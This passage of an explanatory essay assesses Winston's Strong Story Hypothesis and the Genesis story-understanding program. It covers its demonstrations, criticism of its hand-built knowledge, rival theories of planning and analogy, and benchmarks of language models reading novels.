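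Matthew Fay, another of Winston's students, wrote a program that composes new plots from fragments of Shakespearean tragedies and war stories. It also retold *Hansel and Gretel* without Gretel. With nobody to save Hansel, the witch cooks and eats him, and his father kills himself. The story is crude, but its events follow from Gretel's absence. It gives some support to Winston's idea that recombining old stories can produce events nobody has witnessed, though retelling a fairy tale requires far less than human imagination in general.

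### Answering a question by watching

Genesis gets its common sense from written rules, but according to the Directed Perception Hypothesis, much of it should come from perception. Winston explored that idea with a separate program, Rao's Visio-Spatial Reasoning System. In each frame of a video, the program selects the fastest-moving of three objects and computes its speed, its direction and what it is touching. It uses patterns in these measurements to recognize actions such as jumping, giving and taking. The researchers wrote the first patterns by hand, and later versions learned them from labelled examples.

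In the main demonstration, a user tells Genesis that one student gave a ball to another and asks whether the second student took it. Genesis passes the question to Rao's system, which retrieves a stored video that it recognizes as an example of giving. The system also recognizes taking in that video, so it can answer yes without anyone having written a rule that giving involves taking.

Winston admitted that the two programs had managed this "although not regularly", and that kissing and table saws were still too hard for them. The demonstration also covers only half of the hypothesis, because Rao's system processed a recording of a real event and did not have to imagine one.

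### Illustrations, not demonstrations

Genesis can't read stories that people have written for other people. START fails on sufficiently complex sentences, so the researchers rewrote every story to avoid the difficult parts. Winston and Holmes therefore call their results illustrations. They reserve the word "demonstration" for a system that could process many ordinary stories, with statistics on what works and what fails.

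They treat this mainly as a translation problem, which they expect other researchers to solve. That seems too generous to Genesis, because whoever rewrites a story has to decide which events matter and often how they are connected, and those decisions are a large part of understanding it. For example, a reader of *Macbeth* has to work out that Macbeth's murder of Duncan leads to Macduff's flight to England, which leads to the murder of Lady Macduff, but the longer summary of the play in the 2018 report states these connections.

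Critics also complained that Genesis should learn its rules and patterns instead of getting them from its programmers. Winston and Holmes had "mixed feelings" about this. They replied that much of what people know comes from what others tell them, and that giving Genesis a rule in English resembles a parent explaining a story to a child. They still wanted Genesis to learn more on its own. Mark Finlayson had already shown how a program could extract something like concept patterns from Russian folk tales, and the group had begun work on a version of Genesis that would ask questions.

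The reply is partly convincing, since nobody expects a child to work out the idea of a Pyrrhic victory alone. But it fits badly with Winston's own point that people know a great deal that nobody has told them. For example, parents don't usually explain the rule that dead people can't be unhappy.

Rules can also come from a large existing collection. Zhutian Yang, who worked with Winston, tried this with ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that draws on volunteers. For the verb "kill" she found about 100 candidate rules and could turn about half of them into plausibly useful ones. Only five of these were deduction rules, and they mostly repeated what Genesis already had. The rest were explanation rules, such as "someone who wants money may kill."

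Adding all of the roughly 50 rules made no important difference to how Genesis handled the group's stories. In a gangster version of *Macbeth*, Genesis added four new elements for each killing but used none of the new explanation rules. ConceptNet also had surprising gaps. It listed 43 causes of anger, including fishing, but nothing like the rule that harming people angers them, which Genesis uses constantly.

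Winston and Holmes concluded that thousands more rules would let Genesis handle a richer assortment of stories, but that "nothing new would be modeled." They may be right about the kinds of mechanism a reader needs. But the trial was not a good test of how much knowledge a reader needs, because the group had already written rules to suit these stories, which left little for new rules to explain. A fairer trial would use stories that Genesis had failed to understand.

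### Could Genesis be wrong?

Winston and Holmes considered whether their work was science. They drew on the philosopher Clark Glymour, who argued that epicycles, the circles upon circles of ancient astronomy, made a bad theory of the planets because enough of them can approximate any path. A good model should rule out behaviour that never occurs, so they added a mechanism to Genesis only when the program needed it to do something that people do instinctively, quickly or normally. If Genesis then behaved in a way that people don't, that would count against the model. Winston and Holmes wrote that they had seen no such behaviour.

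But the surplus of Pyrrhic victories looks like such behaviour, and the group responded by editing the pattern. Debugging is reasonable, but it means that the group repairs the model after an unhumanlike reading instead of rejecting it. Failures in the other direction don't count against Genesis either, since Winston and Holmes say that where the model is too narrow, they "have much left to do". To run a test that the model could fail, they would have had to settle the rules in advance and then try stories that somebody else had chosen.

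On statistical evaluation, Genesis's developers said they were not building an application. If they had been, they said, they would have compared Genesis with question-answering systems such as IBM's Watson, which won at *Jeopardy!*. They likened Genesis to the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903, and thought public test sets would be appropriate once other systems had a similar range of abilities on a common foundation.

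This explains why they did not enter Genesis in contests, but not why they didn't systematically compare it with people, which matters more for a model of human understanding than for a commercial product. They could have asked volunteers to read the simplified stories and list the themes, then checked how often Genesis found the same ones. Winston and Holmes did list using online volunteers to validate models as an opportunity for future research.

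### From a working program to a claim about primates

The best evidence from Genesis is that nested descriptions, a few kinds of rule and a search for patterns are enough to produce some readings that people would recognize. This supports Winston's hypothesis in one respect, because a small evolutionary change is more likely to have had such large effects if story understanding needs only a few new mechanisms. But a program can produce a humanlike answer in a way that no human brain does, so these mechanisms are only candidates for how people understand stories.

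Genesis also provides no evidence that its mechanisms separate humans from other primates. Applying rules and searching a network are ordinary computing techniques, and Genesis does not show which of them a chimpanzee lacks. Winston and Holmes attribute the difference to nested descriptions, but they took that view from linguistics and animal studies, then built the program to match. Genesis could still help make the claim more precise. Researchers could remove its ability to nest one description inside another and see which readings disappeared. This would predict which kinds of story an animal without merge should fail to follow, and they would then have to test that prediction on animals.

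## How the hypothesis was received and disputed

Few researchers have tested the Strong Story Hypothesis or argued against it in print. Most who mention it do so in an introduction, as a reason to study stories, and some attribute to Winston a weaker claim than he made.

### Cited more often than tested

Mark Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, credited Winston with the view that narrative intelligence is "one of the abilities that sets humans apart". Winston mentioned no other abilities in his formal statement. Riedl's version allows for others, such as cooperation or toolmaking, and omits the claim that stories are the foundation of thought. This version was enough for the research agenda he was proposing, in which computers would understand and tell stories so that they could explain their decisions, train people and learn social norms from fiction.

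*COMPASS* (2022), which describes a program that alerts novelists to things missing from their drafts, makes the claim looser still. Its introduction quotes Winston correctly, but as a version of the idea that understanding how people write and interpret stories is linked to understanding people. Hardly anyone would disagree with that idea, and even someone who thought chimpanzees had stories could accept it. The survey *Computational Storytelling and Emotions* (2022) summarizes both of Winston's hypotheses and takes from Genesis mainly the point that different readers interpret the same story differently. In his chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), Christos Rodosthenous used the foundation claim to explain why he was building a system that reads stories with crowdsourced common sense. *Three Stage Narrative Analysis* (2025) credits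 the Genesis group as a motivation, especially for a program that learns concepts from a few positive and negative examples.

The hypothesis has also reached psychiatry. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) quotes it in support of studying patients' open-ended accounts of themselves. Winston himself thought that some aspects of schizophrenia come from broken story mechanisms, as M. R. O'Connor described in *The Storytelling Computer* (Nautilus, 2019). In his example, a girl can't reach a door handle and fetches an umbrella. Most people infer that she wants to extend her reach, but on Winston's account a person with schizophrenia may infer that she is going out in the rain. His group got Genesis to make the same mistake by switching two lines of code, so that it tried the default explanation before looking for one that connected the story's events. This is one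 of the few predictions about people from Winston's ideas that psychologists could test, by giving patients many such stories and seeing whether their errors follow the pattern.

Press coverage was friendly. A 2011 MIT News profile of the Genesis group quoted only Winston and did not name the hypothesis. O'Connor, who sat in on Winston's course in 2017, went further and suggested that storytelling may have grown out of finding one's way across the land. The anthropologist Michelle Scalise Sugiyama had analyzed nearly 3,000 stories from several continents and found routes, landmarks or the locations of resources in 86 percent of them. Stories are therefore a good way to preserve directions, but people could have started using them that way long after storytelling began. Winston told O'Connor that he, too, thought the ability to put things in order came from spatial navigation. If he was right,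 people share one of the main abilities behind storytelling with many other animals.

O'Connor also described the closest thing to a test of the hypothesis. Wolfgang Yarlott, a Crow student at MIT, reasoned that if Winston was right, Genesis should be able to understand stories from any culture. He wrote new concept patterns for themes such as the successful trickster and the vision quest, then gave Genesis five Crow stories. It made dozens of inferences and found several themes that the text didn't state. In the 2018 report, however, Genesis added only three deductions and three explanations to the 55 stated elements of a Crow creation myth, compared with 32 deductions and three explanations for a gangster version of *Macbeth* with 35 stated elements.

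Yarlott wrote that a failure would have meant "either the hypotheses are wrong or the Genesis system needs more work". Winston's supporters could always have chosen the second explanation. Success wouldn't have settled much either, since a program could handle stories from every culture even if people did most of their thinking without stories.

After Winston died, former colleagues continued parts of the work. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Computing moral hypotheticals*, Dylan Holmes described a system that judges an action by considering what else might have happened. The thesis covers cases such as self-defense, escalating revenge and harm that prevents greater harm. It extends the method Genesis used for "what if" questions, but it doesn't compare people with other primates.

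Others combined hand-built knowledge with language models, which learn to predict text from very large text collections. Randall Davis (2022), in *The Marvin Minsky Institute for Society of Mind Theory*, reported on a grant that had also funded Genesis. In one project, researchers gave a language model fragments of commonsense statements as hints, so that its inferences would be relevant to a particular sentence in a story. In another, a researcher added facts from ConceptNet to GPT-2, an early language model, and had it predict the next step in procedures such as recipes. Davis presented the research as continuing Minsky's ideas rather than testing Winston's.

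The little criticism published has mostly concerned Genesis, especially its hand-written knowledge. *Revisiting the Prepositional-Phrase Attachment Problem Using Explicit Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) calls Genesis perhaps the most prominent story-understanding system, but adds that all such systems can read only "toy stories". Nobody seems to have published a sustained critique of the hypothesis itself, probably because the people who cite it don't depend on it being true. For example, a tool for novelists would work equally well even if Winston was wrong about what separates human intelligence from that of chimpanzees.

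### Does reasoning come before stories?

Researchers disagree about whether stories depend on reasoning or the reverse. Winston told O'Connor that Turing and Minsky were wrong to think reasoning was "the key, not the byproduct".

Most AI researchers who study stories start with reasoning. *Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Story Comprehension* (2014), for example, builds story comprehension out of two existing areas of AI, one dealing with how actions change a situation and the other with how to weigh arguments for conflicting conclusions. On this approach, a reader who learns that someone has left the house needs general reasoning to work out that the person is no longer in the kitchen.

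In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain learns by optimizing many cost functions, which measure how badly it is doing at particular tasks. Citing Winston, they asked what could lead a brain to build stories. They suggested that children might learn by imitating other people's storytelling, or that the components of stories might emerge as the brain learns to plan, by grouping situations and actions into larger units. If the second suggestion is right, planning comes first and supplies the materials for stories.

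Winston and Holmes argued that planning is "just another dimension of the story competence", a view they called controversial. Other researchers saw planning as the basis of thought. Winston and Holmes counted recipes as stories, and reasoned that solving a problem is a kind of recipe following and that devising a recipe is a kind of authoring.

To support this, they built a problem solver whose knowledge consists of "micro stories" in English. One gives a robot the steps for mixing a martini: identify the elements, pour in the gin, pour in the vermouth and add the lemon. Another breaks pouring into smaller steps: put the container above the glass, tilt it and move it back to the table. Steps are broken down this way until they reach actions that the robot simply performs. Winston and Holmes compared these to closing your fingers around a glass, which you can do but can't explain. The same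 program handled the question about why Lu killed his fellow student, using micro stories that specified when to consult its beliefs and when to search for a path between events.

Calling these instructions stories doesn't change how the program works. Since the 1970s, AI researchers have built planners that divide a task into smaller tasks until they reach actions the machine can perform. Winston and Holmes said their program was much like the problem solvers of the AI researcher Pat Langley, except that all its knowledge is in English. They also added the notion of a step. So the martini example shows that someone can write a plan as a story, which few people would have doubted.

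Stories can also be rewritten as plans. Riedl and Michael Young (2010) generated stories with a planner, treating a plot partly as a series of actions that characters take to achieve their goals. *Macbeth* fits this description well, since Macbeth kills the king to take the throne. If being able to rewrite a plan as a story showed that stories were basic, the same reasoning would show that planning was basic too.

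The philosopher Galen Strawson raised a similar problem in *Against Narrativity* (2004). He argued that the claim that making coffee involves narrative is trivial if it means only that you have to think ahead and do things in the right order. The same objection applies to the martini example.

Strawson, however, was mainly disputing two other ideas, that everyone experiences life as a story and that people need to do so to live well. He said he didn't experience his own life that way. But someone who doesn't see his life as a story can still follow *Macbeth* or explain how he missed a train, and Winston's hypothesis requires only abilities of that kind. Winston's inner stories are structures of events, and they don't have to be about the person who has them.

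### What stories might add to planning

Winston and Holmes would have a stronger case if the mechanisms Genesis uses to read stories helped it solve problems that an ordinary planner couldn't. Some of the group's later work moved in this direction. In *Self-Aware Problem Solving*, Winston described how Genesis builds a story of its own reasoning, in its inner language, while answering a question about a murder. Genesis can then use its reading machinery to explain that reasoning. Many programs keep a log of what they do, but they usually need separate machinery to interpret it.

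In *Learning by Asking Questions and Learning by Aligning Stories*, Yang and Winston (2018) had the problem solver learn by asking people questions and by matching one story with another. Its tasks included mixing a martini in a simulated world of blocks, making a fruit salad and replacing a phone battery.

An earlier program in the Genesis project gives a better idea of what matching stories could achieve. It compared the start of an Arab-Israeli war with the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, using an algorithm that biologists developed to compare molecular sequences. In both cases, intelligence analysts saw the enemy preparing to attack, but reasoned that the enemy knew it would lose and so would not attack. Both times the enemy attacked anyway, for political reasons. An analyst who remembered the first case would have known that this seemingly sound reasoning had failed before, and would have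 had grounds to doubt it in the second. A list of steps does not provide that kind of warning.

Researchers have also tried using stories to improve reasoning in language models. In *Can Stories Help LLMs Reason?* (2024), models gave better answers to physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology questions when they first built a narrative around the problem. The approach beat other techniques on two sets of difficult exam questions. But building the narrative also meant selecting the relevant information and stating the causal links, and either could help without a story. A fairer comparison would give the models the same facts and causal links as a plain list.

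### Analogy as a rival foundation

The comparison between the wars also fits a different theory, that thinking is based on analogy. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Analogy as the Core of Cognition* (2001) that a concept is a bundle of analogies and that thinking consists of moving from one bundle to another. On this view, the main achievement is noticing that one war resembles another, and the stories are just what the analyst is comparing. Genesis's ability to find revenge both among Scottish nobles and between countries would also count as analogy.

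Winston and Holmes mentioned Hofstadter's view in a single clause, as a useful alternative perspective, and didn't argue against it. They could have replied that an analogy between two wars requires structured descriptions of both, which an inner story provides. But this reply doesn't cover simpler cases. Hofstadter counts even recognizing an oddly drawn letter A as making an analogy, and it is hard to see how that involves a story.

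Hofstadter's theory therefore covers more of thought than Winston's, but it is hard to test for a similar reason. If every act of recognition counts as an analogy, researchers will find analogies wherever people think, just as they will find stories there if every recipe counts as a story.

### Neural networks and symbols

Winston and Holmes made another controversial claim in 2018, that no neural network can have humanlike intelligence "without the equivalent of a symbolic abstraction layer". They argued partly from engineering, where designers who have one level of a system working can build the next level on top of it without looking inside the first. Winston and Holmes wanted researchers to explain how neurons could support nested descriptions, quick inferences and a search for concepts. They resisted the idea that the best approach to story understanding was to train a network with billions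 of parameters on an enormous number of examples.

Language models are networks of that kind, and they can read stories that people wrote for other people, which Genesis could not. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), by Marzena Karpinska and colleagues, was an early benchmark. It gave models whole novels, most of them recent, and 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false. To get a pair right, a model had to judge both claims correctly, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8 percent of the pairs right.

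In *CLIPPER* (2025), Chau Minh Pham, Yapei Chang and Mohit Iyyer trained small models on about 19,000 computer-generated claims about books, with explanations. Training raised their best model's accuracy on a test set of such claims from 28 to 76 percent.

Other tests from 2025 exposed weaknesses. *PRELUDE*, by Mo Yu and colleagues, tested whether models could judge if an invented account of a character's earlier life was consistent with the original book. In 88 percent of cases, the answer required evidence from several parts of the book. The models trailed people by more than 15 percent, and by more than 30 percent when the researchers also checked the reasoning, because models often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Too Long, Didn't Model*, by Sil Hamilton and colleagues, tested seven models on plot, setting and the passage of time in novels. None kept a stable understanding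 beyond 64,000 tokens, or very roughly 50,000 words.

In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), Kabir Ahuja, Melanie Sclar and Yulia Tsvetkov tested whether language models could find plot holes. They took a fact from the first part of a story, rewrote the later parts as if it were false, and joined the rewritten parts to the original opening. Models struggled to spot the contradictions, especially in longer stories, and extra reasoning didn't reliably help. Detected plot holes were also more than 50 percent more common in the models' summaries than in the human originals, and more than 100 percent more common in stories the models generated.

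Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what such networks can do. Even so, they count against Winston and Holmes's advice about method, at least for engineering, because researchers got programs to read ordinary novels without first working out which rules and representations a reader needs. The advice is easier to defend for the study of human intelligence. Winston and Holmes complained that statistical methods reveal little about how people understand stories, and a high score doesn't refute that, particularly when the reasoning behind a correct answer is wrong.

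The claim about symbols is harder to assess because the words "the equivalent of" might cover a symbolic layer that a network learned without anyone designing it. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found something like this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They gave a language model short stories in which two characters change the state of objects, sometimes without seeing what the other has done. The model used internal markers to link each character to an object and its state, and later to look up what a character believed. Genesis does a similar job with explicit rules. Given a summary of *Les Misérables*, it infers that Inspector Javert still thinks Jean Valjean is a criminal because Javert wasn't there when Valjean repented.

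The claim could be true if these learned markers count as a symbolic layer, but it would no longer be a reason to doubt large networks, since training can produce the layer. Otherwise, networks can track characters' beliefs without such a layer, and a defender of the claim has to specify what else humanlike intelligence requires.

None of this bears on the difference between humans and other primates. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with the products of human storytelling, and their success isn't evidence of which abilities apes lack. It also leaves the foundation claim open, because a model learns about stories and mathematics from the same text. Researchers could investigate the connection in machines by training two similar models, one of them without any narratives, and comparing how well they reason. It would be hard to decide what to remove, because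 Winston's definition of a story includes even recipes.
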